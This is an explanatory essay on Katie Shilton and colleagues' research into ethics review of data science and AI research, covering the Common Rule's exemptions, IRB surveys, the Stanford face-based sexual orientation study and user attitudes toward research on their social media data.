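# Katie Shilton on ethics review and accountability in computing and AI research

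## The rules for research on people, and the studies they miss

Katie Shilton, a professor of information studies at the University of Maryland, works on the ethics of technology and data. According to *Katie Shilton*, a short profile by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, she led the PERVADE project on the ethics of big data research and is a co-principal investigator of TRAILS, the National Science Foundation's institute for trustworthy AI in law and society. PERVADE (Pervasive Data Ethics for Computational Research) began in 2017 with $3 million from the foundation. It studied pervasive data, the rich information about people that digital interaction generates and computers can analyse. Zimmer's *New NSF Grant Project* announced a team of seven that included Zimmer, Shilton's Maryland colleague Jessica Vitak and the ethicist Jacob Metcalf.

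Shilton and her co-authors hold that the committees that review research on people in the United States are necessary, but that they never consider much of the harm data science can do. Whether that is right depends first on what the committees are allowed to consider, which is mostly set by federal regulation.

### What a review board does

American research ethics law grew out of medical scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left poor Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis so that researchers could follow the course of the disease. In *Where are human subjects in Big Data research*, Metcalf and Crawford (2016) trace the law's history from Tuskegee to the National Research Act, which Congress passed in 1974. The act created a national commission, which published the Belmont Report in 1979.

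The Belmont Report rests on three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as capable of deciding for themselves and protecting those who are not. The requirement for informed consent comes from this principle. Beneficence means keeping harm low and benefit high. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that researchers do not keep choosing poor or captive people as subjects because they are easy to reach.

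The Belmont Report had no legal force of its own, but federal officials based binding regulations on it. The core of those regulations has been called the Common Rule since 1991 because many agencies apply the same text. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), 15 departments and agencies adopted the rule alongside the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The rule covers research that those agencies conduct, fund or otherwise regulate. It generally does not cover a company that experiments on its own customers with its own money.

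The judging itself happens at universities and hospitals, in institutional review boards (IRBs). The eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, the government's online edition of the regulation, gives the text in force in June 2026. An IRB needs at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, demand changes or refuse it, and university officials cannot approve what the board has not. Before approving, the board must find that:

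- the researchers have minimised risks to subjects, and the remaining risk is reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge;
- the selection of subjects is fair;
- people will give informed consent, unless the board waives it;
- where relevant, there are adequate protections for privacy and for subjects' safety.

Consent can be waived when the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm subjects' rights or welfare, and the study would be impracticable without the waiver.

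### How a data study gets past the board

These rules apply only to research with a "human subject", a term the regulation defines more narrowly than ordinary speech does. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher gets information through intervention or interaction, such as a blood draw or an interview. A living person is also a human subject if the researcher "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information" about them.

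Someone who downloads a million profiles interacts with nobody, so the study has human subjects only if the information is both identifiable and private. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows the person's identity or can readily find it out. Removing the names may therefore take the study outside the rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that even a genome sequence without a name or address attached does not count as readily identifiable. Private information includes behaviour in settings where people can reasonably expect no one to be observing or recording, and information that people provide for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay unpublished, such as a medical record. An open social media post fits neither description well, so a study of a million such posts may have no human subjects, even though it is research about people.

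Even if the data are identifiable and private, a study can still be exempt as secondary research, meaning the reuse of information that someone collected for another purpose. The study qualifies if the information is "publicly available". It can also qualify with data that are not public, if the researcher records them in a form that does not readily reveal identities, contacts nobody and does not re-identify anyone. Because either route is enough, a researcher with public data does not have to promise not to re-identify people. Metcalf and Crawford point out that many of the sources data researchers find most interesting contain information that is private yet publicly available.

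An archived government guide for grant applicants, *Frequently Asked Questions From Applicants*, quotes an earlier version of the exemption that covered only "existing" data. Cornell's board used similar reasoning when it cleared a professor's part in the Facebook emotional contagion study because the company already held the data.

A data study that does reach a full board gets a lighter review than a drug trial would. Continuing review of the study ends once only data analysis remains, unless the board decides otherwise. Under the regulation, the board must also exclude "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" from the risks it considers.

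Metcalf and Crawford argue that these provisions share an assumption that the danger to people depends on what kind of data a researcher obtains and how, not on what the researcher does with it afterwards, so data that is already public should pose no new risk. Their best counterexample is a file of 173 million taxi rides that New York City's taxi commission released in 2013, with the drivers' medallion numbers disguised. Outsiders soon undid the disguise and could work out a driver's annual income and infer a home address. One data scientist showed that the file, combined with other public information, could reveal the movements of well-known actors and the likely home addresses of people who visited strip clubs. Someone else used prayer times to guess which drivers were devout Muslims. Metcalf and Crawford concede that the commission had botched the disguise, but a better one would mainly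 have protected the drivers, because the file also included drop-off points, which show where passengers are likely to live.

There is a case for the exemptions. Social scientists had complained for decades about rules designed for medical experiments. In 1979 the sociologist Troy Duster and two colleagues pointed out that a field study of racial discrimination in housing becomes hard to do if every landlord must first consent. When HHS proposed revising the rule in 2015, it argued that reviewing low-risk, unintrusive research wastes time better spent elsewhere. A National Academies committee had already recommended leaving most public data out. The HHS draft, which Metcalf and Crawford attacked, would have excluded such research from the rule altogether. The final text of January 2017 instead kept public data on the list of exemptions. This was a smaller change than they feared, but an exempt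 study of this kind still doesn't need a board's vote.

The current text of the Common Rule has generally applied since January 2019, but it may soon change. In July 2025 HHS dismissed Molly Klote, who had spent six months as head of its Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees ethics review boards. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reported that she had just secured money from the Department of Veterans Affairs for a staff member to study parts of the revised rule. HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* then included the Common Rule in its planned deregulation, giving more exemptions for "certain low-risk research activities" as one example. *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a hostile commentary, reported that officials were still drafting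 the proposal in September 2026.

The Congressional Research Service has raised nearly the opposite question with Congress, asking whether current protections are enough when researchers reuse identifiable private information to build AI, and whether "identifiable" is still a meaningful category when AI makes it easier to re-identify people in data. The regulation already requires agencies to re-examine that definition at least every four years. If HHS widens the exemptions while still treating public data as harmless, more of the work that worries Shilton and her colleagues will go unreviewed.

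### A rule built around the physician

Metcalf and Crawford's explanation of why the rule fits data science so badly starts with the relationship between physician and patient. A patient trusts a physician to act in the patient's best interest. When the same physician enrols the patient in a study, the physician also serves society's interest in the results, which can conflict with the patient's. On their reading, consent rules manage this change of role by requiring the patient to learn, and accept, that the physician may for now be serving someone else as well. The Belmont Report therefore distinguished practice from research and required review of any activity with an element of research.

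Data scientists have no patients in their care, so there is no moment when care turns into research and no obvious point at which to stop and ask. Their ordinary work is itself iterative research, in which they analyse, adjust and analyse again. Where consent exists at all, it is often only agreement to terms of service that few people read.

The line between practice and research produces odd results even in hospitals. In one well-known case, researchers had intensive care staff follow a checklist of accepted steps when inserting catheters. According to Metcalf and Crawford, this saved 1,500 lives and $200 million in 18 months. The team then faced penalties because it had not obtained consent from each patient and practitioner.

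The missing duty of care cannot be the whole explanation, as Metcalf and Crawford partly acknowledge. Psychologists, like researchers in many other fields, owe their volunteers no medical care, but the rule still covers them because they deal with their subjects face to face. Distance from subjects matters at least as much, since a data scientist may never communicate with any of the people whose data they study.

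The bioethicist Michelle Meyer also thinks the old rules suit online experiments badly, and concludes that companies should be free of them. She argues that critics scrutinise the change a company tests but not the existing version, which may be worse and which nobody consented to either. Metcalf and Crawford agree with much of her criticism of the rules but reject her conclusion. They read the history of medical ethics as a bargain in which researchers earned the right to regulate themselves by agreeing to enforceable norms, and they still think the IRB is the best place for academic data researchers to do the same.

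### The Stanford face study

In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that a deep neural network could infer from photographs of faces whether people were gay or straight better than human judges could. Sandelson (2018), a critic of the work, notes that the data came from dating websites, where people had stated their own orientation, and that everyone in the sample was white and either gay or straight. Wang and Kosinski also claimed that their findings supported the theory that hormone exposure in the womb shapes sexuality (LSE, *Deep neural networks and the rise of the AI gaydar*).

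Stanford's review board approved this study, according to the LGBTQ Institute's *AI Research Is in Desperate Need of an Ethical Watchdog*. The study is still a good test of the rule, because approval was likely at every step.

The older definition of a human subject applied in 2017. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a researcher had to obtain either data through intervention or interaction with a person, or identifiable private information. Collecting dating profiles involves no contact with the people in them. Faces are highly identifiable, so the dispute would have been over whether the profiles were private. People post dating profiles for strangers to see, but not for use in research. A review board could have decided that the profiles were public and that the people in them were therefore not human subjects. Even if it considered the profiles private, it could have exempted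 the research because the data already existed and were publicly available.

Full review would have changed little, because the board must weigh risks to subjects, and these subjects had already declared their orientation. The people most at risk are others whose pictures someone might later run through a similar program. They are not subjects of the study, and a board is supposed to leave such long-range effects aside.

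The current wording gives a cautious board slightly more grounds for requiring review, because it covers researchers who "generate" identifiable private information, and predicting a named stranger's sexuality looks a lot like that. But a board could also conclude that the wording doesn't cover such predictions, because the regulation's own examples of private information are things people do unobserved or hand over themselves, and an inference is neither.

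Robinson's *A Murky World* (2024), a University of Maryland article, reports Shilton and Vitak's main objections to Wang and Kosinski's study: it drew on pseudoscience that ties physiology to binary sexual identities, it could cause harm downstream, and the fact that data is public does not mean people consented to every research use. Vitak alone makes the sharpest criticisms, saying that such studies often come from a wish to prove that something can be done, without asking whether it should be, and that Wang and Kosinski "didn't consider" the countries where being gay can mean prison or worse.

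That last charge goes too far, because Wang and Kosinski had thought about the danger. Keele University's *Using AI to determine queer sexuality is misconceived and dangerous*, which criticises the study, acknowledges that they warned of homophobic uses themselves. That warning was a large part of their defence. Kosinski told The Verge that the findings upset the researchers too and that he would be happy to be proved wrong. The dispute is over whether the warning justified building and publishing what they were warning about.

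It justifies less if the science is weak, and there are reasons to think it is. Privacy International's *Questions continue about study claiming that AI can infer sexual orientation* describes a reanalysis in which answers to a handful of yes/no questions about how people present themselves predicted sexual orientation almost as well as the software did. That does not prove the network relied on the same cues, but it leaves much less for hormones to explain. In *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, the statistician Andrew Gelman later discussed results from the anonymised data that differed from the published ones by more than the small amount the release notes had led users to expect, though he said he did not know the full story. The data also came with a request that nobody use them for new research, a condition the people in the dating profiles had no chance to set.

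The American Psychological Association, whose journal was about to publish the paper, put it under "ethical review" only after the public outcry. Metcalf said at the time that the field had no consistent standards or transparent review practices. Shilton said in the Maryland article that when PERVADE surveyed people who study social media, "no one agreed on research ethics in this space."

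## What researchers and review boards thought and did, 2015–2017

Shilton's earlier studies had found more agreement among researchers than that remark suggests. Shortly before PERVADE began, she and her colleagues asked people who work with online data what ethical problems they ran into and how they handled them. They then asked review board staff how well they could judge such work. Shilton hoped researchers had already worked out some norms that boards could learn from.

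### Who raises the ethical questions

Shilton and Sayles (2016) interviewed 20 researchers who used open online datasets. Some were faculty at American and European universities, and others worked in consulting firms or industrial labs. Shilton's *Emerging Ethics Norms in Social Media Research*, an essay for a 2015 workshop, reports that none of the 20 said a review board had directly challenged the ethics of their work. The challenges came from peer reviewers, funding agencies and colleagues from other disciplines.

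The boards were still involved. In *Beyond the Belmont Principles*, Vitak, Shilton and Ashktorab (2016) quote an interviewee who complained that academics had to comply with "really extreme IRB" while companies had no board at all. The interviewees seem to have seen boards as a source of requirements, while other people pointed out problems the interviewees had missed. The exemptions probably explain part of this, since a board has little chance to object to a study it never fully reviews.

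Many of the interviewees' worries were familiar, such as consent, privacy and the limits that platforms set, but others had barely appeared in the literature. Researchers feared people would take their messages for spam and felt uneasy about judging the people they studied. Many also felt that companies and governments were using the same data anyway, so academics should not have to hold back. In practice they collected less data, reported it in aggregate or removed data from people who had not consented. Most wanted more help, either a code of conduct or a shared stock of examples and techniques.

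### What 263 researchers agreed on

Vitak and her co-authors built a survey from these interviews and ran it for four weeks in April and May 2015. They emailed about 2,800 people, most of whom had published papers at computing and information conferences, and posted the link on social media and mailing lists. They received 263 responses. Nearly four in five respondents worked at universities, and 35 worked in industry.

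They were split on consent. Only 22% thought informed consent was always necessary for collecting online data. The figure rose to 52% for personal information and 65% for potentially sensitive information, but was only 44% for data from minors. Their behaviour was just as divided. While 36% said they had never used online data without consent, 35% said they did so often or very often.

Respondents agreed much more on other practices. Most said researchers should remove people from a dataset on request (92%), ask colleagues about research ethics (87%) and ask their review board (73%). Smaller majorities said researchers should share results with the people they study (69%) and tell them why they are collecting the data (66%). Vitak and colleagues presented these as norms that go beyond the Belmont Report, under the headings of transparency, deliberation with colleagues and caution in sharing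 results.

The third of those norms has less support than it appears to. It rests on 89% agreement that researchers should think about edge cases and outliers when *designing* a study, which is good advice for purely statistical reasons. When respondents were asked about removing unique individuals before sharing data, they were favourable on average, but their opinions varied widely.

Opinions also varied widely on deceiving participants and on ignoring a website's terms of service when necessary to get data. The average answer leaned against both, and the paper's three authors could not agree on either practice. Only 21% of respondents said deception was never acceptable, and most of the others wanted consent, minimal risk or both. Researchers also disagreed about what makes data public. One thought anything visible without logging in was fair to use, while a computer science professor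 generally avoided scraping public sources because research can depart too far from the setting in which people posted.

### Does discipline or workplace explain the split?

Several interviewees explained all this by saying that people in other disciplines, especially computer science, cared less. Others suspected the same of industry. Vitak and colleagues concluded that both suspicions were mistaken, though their evidence is fairly good on discipline and weak on industry.

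To test the idea, they combined nine statements into a score for "codified" ethics, or agreement with the kind of thing that formal codes and review boards call for. The average was 4.00 out of 5. They then used a regression to predict the score from sex, discipline, workplace, education and country. Discipline did not predict it. Working in industry predicted a lower score (p = .02), but the regression as a whole was not significant (p = .15) and explained about 2% of the variation. The industry result is shaky because, with seven predictors, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 13% of the time if the predictors were independent.

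The paper's claim that its data "disprove narratives of difference" between industry and academia is also too strong. The regression used government and non-profit workers, only about a dozen people, as its comparison group, so it never compared industry with universities directly. Academics averaged 4.02 and industry researchers 3.75, a gap of more than half a standard deviation. A follow-up test did not find this gap significant, but a rough direct comparison, assuming both groups varied about as much as the whole sample, puts it at around three standard errors, which would normally count as significant. Industry researchers may well hold these norms somewhat less firmly, but the survey included only 35 of them, too few to settle the question.

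The score is also a poor measure of views on disputed practices, because it consists mostly of statements that respondents broadly accept. For the disputed practices, the team compared disciplines statement by statement and found a significant difference only on deception, which communication scholars accepted more readily than computer and information scientists did. The paper reports no similar comparison between workplaces.

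Respondents differed more clearly on whether academics consider the ethics of data collection more than industry researchers do. Academics tended to agree (3.69 out of 5), while industry researchers were neutral (2.97). Social scientists agreed more strongly than computer scientists.

### Who answered, and what researchers do in practice

Even if every response came from the emailed list, fewer than one in ten people on it answered. People who answer a survey about research ethics presumably care more about the subject than those who don't. Vitak and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and the risk that respondents gave the answers that sounded best, but they point out that the survey was anonymous and that the written answers showed a wide range of experience. One respondent had thought about a personal code "but probably not enough". Shilton's slides, *Changing Practices in Big Data Research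 Ethics*, list "It is ok to break the rules" among the answers that show room for growth.

Self-selection probably inflates the agreement more than the disagreement. If people interested in ethics disagree about terms of service, the rest of the field is unlikely to be more united.

Later studies suggest that practice lags well behind stated belief. In *Researcher Views and Practices around Informing, Getting Consent, and Sharing Research Outputs* (2020), Proferes and Walker surveyed 52 researchers who used public Twitter data. Only 6 of 45 had sought consent when no board required it, and 10 of 46 had informed users in some other way. The comparison with the 66% who favoured notification in 2015 is imperfect, because these were different people and some worked with millions of tweets. Twitter offered no practical way to contact so many users. Some respondents also worried that contact would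 make users anxious or change their behaviour.

Of those 48 researchers, 27 had taken Twitter work through ethics review. Zimmer and Proferes had earlier found that only 4% of published Twitter papers mentioned any review. Proferes and Walker infer that many researchers go through review without saying so in print. That surely explains part of the gap, but their volunteers may also have been unusually careful.

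Papers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, show a similar pattern. *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* (2021) cites a finding that fewer than 0.8% of studies in the field since 2006 had sought board approval. In the papers that *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021) analysed by hand, 41% of the approvals were for collecting data, often directly from people, and only 12% were for scraping.

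For the most recent survey, Zimmer and Vitak gathered responses in late 2023 and early 2024 from 152 members of the Association of Internet Researchers and 73 members of the International Communication Association. Zimmer, Vitak and colleagues (2025) report potential gaps in preparedness and training in *AoIR Ethics in Action*, but their conference summary gives no figures for these gaps. Researchers had asked for shared learning resources in the 2016 interviews. Vitak writes in *Ethical Considerations for Pervasive Data Research* that she, Zimmer and Casey Fiesler received funding in 2024 to develop ethics teaching materials for computer and data science.

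### How review boards rate themselves

Vitak, Proferes, Shilton and Ashktorab (2017) studied staff at 59 American IRBs in *Ethics Regulation in Social Computing Research*. Zimmer later presented the main figures at a federal workshop, which Gary Evans covered for a clinical trade publication. Of the respondents, 93% said that online data raise research ethics issues. Only 55% believed their board was well versed in the technical side of collecting such data, and 57% believed it had the expertise to keep up with changes in online technology. The study also found "a lack of consensus among IRB staff about what should be reviewed" (quoted in Proferes and Walker).

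Zimmer and Chapman surveyed 77 board members between November 2018 and July 2019 for *Ethical Review Boards and Pervasive Data Research* (2020) and got more negative answers. A quarter agreed that their colleagues were well versed in the technical aspects of pervasive data, and nearly half said so of the ethical aspects. Seventy per cent said their institution offered no specific training. The two surveys asked different people about differently described data, so the drop from 55% to 25% on technical knowledge does not necessarily mean that boards got worse.

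Boards had made little visible progress on written guidance. In data from 2007–08, according to Relias Media's *Internet research raises institutional review boards*, under 8% of boards had guidelines or checklists for internet research and another 17% were developing them. A decade later, 4 of 59 respondents (7%) in Zimmer and Chapman's survey had such materials for pervasive data, and 11 (19%) said their boards were developing them.

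Zimmer and Chapman also described eleven invented studies and asked members how their board would probably classify each one. The answers could range from "not human subjects research" to review by the full board. Expedited review, one step below full review, usually means one or two experienced members decide. Between 40 and 46 people judged each of the five studies below.

| Proposed study | Not human subjects | Exempt | Expedited | Full board |
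|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape newspaper comments to predict elections, breaking the site's terms | 27.5% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| Copy newspaper comments by hand to study individuals' politics, within the terms | 56.8% | 22.7% | 15.9% | 4.5% |
| Reuse another researcher's de-identified archive of public tweets | 56.5% | 28.3% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| Combine students' mental health records with their social media, with consent | 0% | 0% | 43.2% | 56.8% |
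| Scrape dating photos through a fake profile to predict sexual preference or behaviour | 6.5% | 4.3% | 21.7% | 67.4% |

The studies in the first two rows both collect usernames without telling anyone. The second examines individuals, so if anything it is more intrusive, but far fewer members would send it to the full board. The obvious difference is that the first study breaches the newspaper's terms of service. The federal definition of a human subject does not mention terms of service. Members who reached quite different verdicts on the first study also cited the terms of service as a reason.

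The study in the last row resembles the Stanford face study, which a board had approved. Two-thirds of the members expected full review, and only 5 of 46 thought their board would exempt the study or treat it as outside the rules. This is some evidence that boards are stricter than the wording of the regulation requires. But a board can still approve a study after full review. The members also answered after the public outcry over the Stanford paper, and the fake profile may have bothered them more than the prediction.

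Interview studies help explain the scatter. *It's the Wild, Wild West* (2020) reports on 22 American board members who thought digital data added risk, for example through leaks or unauthorised reuse, but struggled to say what direct harm would follow. In *Reasoning "Uncharted Territory"* (2019), Sellers, Samuel and Derrick interviewed 19 ethics committee members and 14 researchers. Many of the committee members felt they lacked the expertise to review social media research, and the researchers largely agreed.

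Some offices compromise. UMass' *social media research guidance* says its office has preferred some oversight, but in the lowest risk category, because the field has no consensus on whether oversight is needed.

### Boards as advisers, peer reviewers as referees

Shilton concluded from the interviews and the 2015 survey that review boards might do more good by advising on a study's design than by enforcing rules once the design is finished. She noted that some industrial labs were already trying this. Early advice matters in data research because researchers can easily leave a sensitive field out of a scraper before collection starts. Vitak and colleagues also urged researchers to talk to their boards before collecting any online data, even when the rules do not require it, so that both sides would learn.

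The later surveys suggest this would be harder to put into practice. Most of Zimmer and Chapman's respondents did not think their boards had technical knowledge, and a board without it can't give much technical advice. Boards might gain that knowledge through consultations, as Vitak and colleagues hoped, but only if someone starts them. Even among the volunteers in the 2015 survey, only 58% had ever discussed research ethics with a board, so a purely advisory service would mostly reach people who already ask for advice.

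A board that has helped to design a study also loses some independence, because it will find it harder to turn the study down. Vitak and coauthors point out that colleagues may struggle to be honest about each other's projects, and that boards have the advantage of being further from those social pressures. This is a reason to add advice to a board's work while keeping its power to refuse studies.

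Shilton thought peer reviewers could also serve as ethics referees. Reviewers were already doing this informally, academics take their judgement seriously, and anonymity lets them be blunt. The main weaknesses she named were that review usually comes after the research is finished, too late to prevent harm during the study, and that reviewers vary in how well they can spot a problem.

Referees can still affect what gets published, and they can consider the long-range effects that a board is supposed to ignore. *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?* reports that several language researchers in 2021 thought ethics review at their conferences was unnecessary because boards already covered everything. They were wrong, because boards don't cover those long-range effects. Machine learning researchers seem open to ethics review at publication, since a strong majority in the survey behind *Ethics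 and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* thought institutions in their field should assess potential harms before work is published.

### From common practice to good practice

All of this depends on a step from descriptive ethics, which records what people believe and do, to normative ethics, which concerns what they ought to do. That step is open to objection because researchers can agree on something and be wrong. They also have an interest in the answer, since consent requirements and deletion requests make their work harder. And a survey of researchers leaves out the people they study, many of whom do not know that anyone collects their posts.

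Shilton concedes in her essay that agreement within a community does not make a practice right, that outsiders still need to deliberate about it, and that researchers will probably never regulate themselves entirely. The published survey paper says that ethical principles "are not made by majority rule". She treats consensus as a first step, because a board can learn from it what researchers already regard as reasonable.

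That modest claim holds up. A board can expect little resistance if it requires researchers to delete people's data on request, but it would need to justify a ban on breaking terms of service. However, the survey cannot show which shared attitudes should become rules. Interviewees also widely felt that academics should be free to use whatever companies and governments use, and Shilton did not recommend that view to anyone.

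In some of their final recommendations, Vitak and colleagues openly went beyond what respondents had agreed on. They asked researchers to report biases in their samples and to respect the norms of the place where people posted. They also judged the Golden Rule, which many respondents had offered as their personal code, a good start but not enough. A researcher who asks "would I take part in this?" answers from a researcher's position, and may see no harm in a study of sexual orientation if they live where being gay is legal. Vitak and colleagues therefore told researchers to consider the consequences for the most vulnerable people in the data before collecting any of it.

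## Awareness and power: a proposal for research with digital data, 2017–2023

The 2015 survey had asked only researchers, so PERVADE's members went on to study public opinion. One member, Casey Fiesler, and two colleagues revisited an experiment that had caused an uproar in 2014.

### The Facebook experiment and its critics

For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 of its users saw in the News Feed, the page where people read their friends' posts. One group saw fewer posts containing positive words, and another saw fewer containing negative words. Each time a user viewed the feed, Facebook hid each of these posts with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user. For control groups, it hid posts at random. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two Cornell researchers were testing whether emotions spread through text alone. They found a tiny effect. People who saw fewer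 positive posts then used about one fewer positive word in every thousand.

According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, the outrage was mainly about users having agreed to nothing beyond Facebook's standard terms and the lack of any meaningful outside ethics review. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, accepted that the Common Rule did not bind a private company, but he was still concerned that Facebook's practices might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

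*Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) found other complaints in its analysis of 2,790 reader comments on 20 news articles about the experiment. Some commenters had not known that Facebook ran experiments and compared themselves to lab rats. Others were alarmed to learn that an algorithm chose which posts they saw, and worried about missing a friend's call for help. Some, many of them non-users, blamed Facebook's users for trusting the company. Others saw nothing remarkable, because companies test changes on their customers all the time. Commenters rarely considered any benefit from the research, which a review board must weigh against the risks.

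Comments can't show how common each view was, but these show that Facebook's users and critics had no shared expectation for a researcher to meet. Commenters were often surprised by each other. Hallinan and colleagues still think that asking people to opt in, even without revealing the exact design, might have answered some of the main complaints.

### What makes users more or less comfortable

In May and June 2019, Shilton, Vitak and their colleague Sarah Gilbert ran a more controlled study, showing 350 American Facebook users 35 short scenarios each. The scenarios varied at random in who wanted the data, which posts they collected, what for, and whether they told anyone. Users rated each scenario from 0 to 100 for how appropriate and how concerning it was. Because the details varied independently, the team could estimate how much each one affected the ratings.

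Awareness of the research had the largest effect on users' ratings. Asking for consent beforehand raised the appropriateness rating by 2.6 points compared with telling people afterwards, and never telling them lowered it by 1.8. Users were also less comfortable with research on posts about their sexual habits than on posts about food, and research to assess their mental health concerned them more than research to improve the site. Whether humans or computers did the analysis made no measurable difference.

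The team repeated the exercise in September 2020 with 407 users of dating apps, 402 of Instagram and 403 of Reddit. Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak, in *When research is the context* (2023), call consent the factor with the greatest impact on all three. Their own averages suggest that the purpose of the research mattered about as much, and on Instagram more. These are the appropriateness ratings for two ways of handling consent and two of the eleven purposes:

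| Scenario | Dating apps | Instagram | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers get consent first | 69.5 | 60.0 | 62.2 |
| Researchers never tell users | 66.0 | 55.2 | 51.2 |
| Purpose: combat online harassment | 69.6 | 60.9 | 62.9 |
| Purpose: predict sexuality or sexual preferences | 65.6 | 50.2 | 49.4 |

On Instagram, the gap between the two purposes is more than twice the gap between asking users first and never telling them. The comparison somewhat favours purpose, which had eleven options to consent's four, because the extremes of a larger set tend to lie further apart. On Reddit, consent reduced concern more than purpose did. Still, getting consent to predict people's sexuality would not address everything users object to. Yet the Common Rule can exempt a study of public data whatever its purpose.

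The levels of these ratings are harder to interpret than the differences. Dating-app users gave the average scenario 67 for "appropriate" and 69 for "concerning". Some may sincerely have held both views, but others may have agreed with whatever statement they were shown. Low concern may not mean approval either. Lenhart and Shilton (2025) studied young adults' views on researchers' access to TikTok data, and their title, *I Feel Like All of This Is Already Happening Anyways*, sounds more like resignation than consent.

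After the Facebook survey, Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton wrote that users' ratings show what users expect, and that researchers must weigh those expectations against other risks and the value of the knowledge gained.

### Why consent often fails at scale

In 2021 Shilton, Moss and six colleagues published *Excavating awareness and power in data science*, which they called a manifesto for trustworthy research with pervasive data. They regard the Belmont principles as necessary but incomplete, because people expect researchers to ask for consent and researchers often can't.

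Part of the problem is practical, since a dataset may cover millions of people and the researcher may not know who they are. Identifying them in order to ask would mean collecting more personal data.

Consent is also problematic in principle. Shilton and colleagues draw on the legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, who argue that consent works best when people are asked for it rarely, can easily imagine the harm and have a lot at stake. Requests to join a study are rare enough, but the harms of data research are hard to picture, and it is unclear whether people think about the stakes at all.

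The manifesto's goal is therefore trustworthiness rather than trust. Researchers can control whether they deserve trust, but they can't fully control whether people trust them, especially if the data comes from a company that people already distrust.

### Lessons from ethnography

Shilton and her co-authors used ethnography as a model. Ethnographers spend long periods among people, observing their lives and often taking part. Like data scientists, they combine many kinds of observation and draw inferences from the patterns. They also have a bad history to learn from, since early American and European ethnographers worked among indigenous peoples, who often saw them as an arm of colonial government.

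The manifesto's main cautionary tale is *Tearoom Trade*, Laud Humphreys's study of sex between men in public toilets, which began as a 1968 dissertation. Humphreys hid that he was a researcher and used licence plate numbers to identify the men. The study improved public attitudes to homosexuality, and some scholars still defend it. But some faculty at his university wanted to revoke his degree, and a *Washington Post* columnist accused sociologists of spying on people, as everyone else did. Humphreys had combined publicly visible information into a record that could have ruined the men he studied, and the people who re-identified New York's taxi drivers did much the same with a computer.

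Ethnographers responded to cases like this and to their colonial past over several decades. They criticised their own field, brought in scholars from more varied backgrounds and began to study powerful people as well as powerless ones. They also learned to work with review boards. The anthropologist Patricia Marshall found in 2003 that boards without experience of ethnography gave their most intense scrutiny to fairly harmless studies. She recommended putting ethnographers on boards and documenting good consent practice. According to Shilton and colleagues, these changes eased the problem.

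They say data scientists' difficulties with boards closely mirror those of ethnographers, but the similarity is only partial. Boards lack expertise in both cases. However, ethnographers suffered from too much review, while many data studies get almost none. More expertise would help boards judge the studies they see, but wouldn't bring exempt studies before them.

An ethnographer has to deal with people face to face, and those people can refuse to talk. Someone who scrapes a website faces no such check. The manifesto identifies this as the main limit of its analogy, and much of its proposal is an attempt to recreate deliberately the constraints that physical presence places on an ethnographer.

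### Negotiating entry at a distance

Ethnographers begin by negotiating entry, or entrée. They explain their aims, keep talking to people as the research goes on and try to give something useful in return. Later they may check their findings with participants by showing them quotations, analysis or conclusions. Participants can correct mistakes, and researchers treat them as experts on their own lives. In collaborative ethnography, participants also help set the research goals and write up the results.

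As a starting point for data science, Shilton and colleagues suggest website pop-ups, like those European privacy law has made familiar, that would explain the research and its risks and let people opt out. They also suggest spending time in an online community, talking to its gatekeepers and involving members in the research. They are less specific about checking findings, but a data scientist could presumably show draft results to a forum's moderators or members before publishing.

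The pop-up is the weakest of these ideas. Researchers who scrape a site usually can't add anything to it, so they would need the platform's cooperation. And if consent works best when people give it rarely, another pop-up is a poor way to inform them.

Opt-outs can also bias the sample. Shilton and her co-authors note that marginalised communities are often more reluctant to take part in this kind of research, because of fears that include surveillance and deportation. If a minority makes up 10% of a platform's users, and 30% of its members opt out compared with 5% of everyone else, its share of the data falls to about 7.6%. Shilton and her co-authors also want research to represent such groups better, so this bias is a drawback by their own standards.

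They don't address this bias directly, but they ask researchers to define the community they are studying and pay attention to who is missing, which should at least discourage sweeping conclusions. Their emphasis on participation is a better answer, since people who would refuse a stranger's study might join one they had helped to shape. But participation takes time, and it is much easier to arrange with one forum than with a whole platform.

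### Secrets, broadcasts, espionage and exhaust

How much a researcher has to explain depends on what people already know. Shilton and her co-authors sort digital traces on two scales, from private to public and from intentional to automatic. They named the four corners of the resulting grid:

| | Intentional | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | Secrets: texts to a spouse, family photos | Espionage: thermostat records, a phone's location |
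| **Public** | Broadcasts: tweets | Exhaust: CCTV footage, satellite images of a home |

People who tweet know that their tweets exist, but they may not know that researchers collect them. People whose phones log their movements may not know about the log or its use in research, so researchers have to tell them about both. The proposal usefully corrects the Common Rule's approach because it does not exempt data from scrutiny just for being public.

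The 2020 survey supports the private–public scale. Instagram and Reddit users were clearly more concerned about research on their direct messages than on hashtags or posts from throwaway accounts. Evidence for the other scale is limited. Dating-app users were about as concerned about location data (68.6) as about profile photos (70.8), though they may expect an app that matches people nearby to know where they are.

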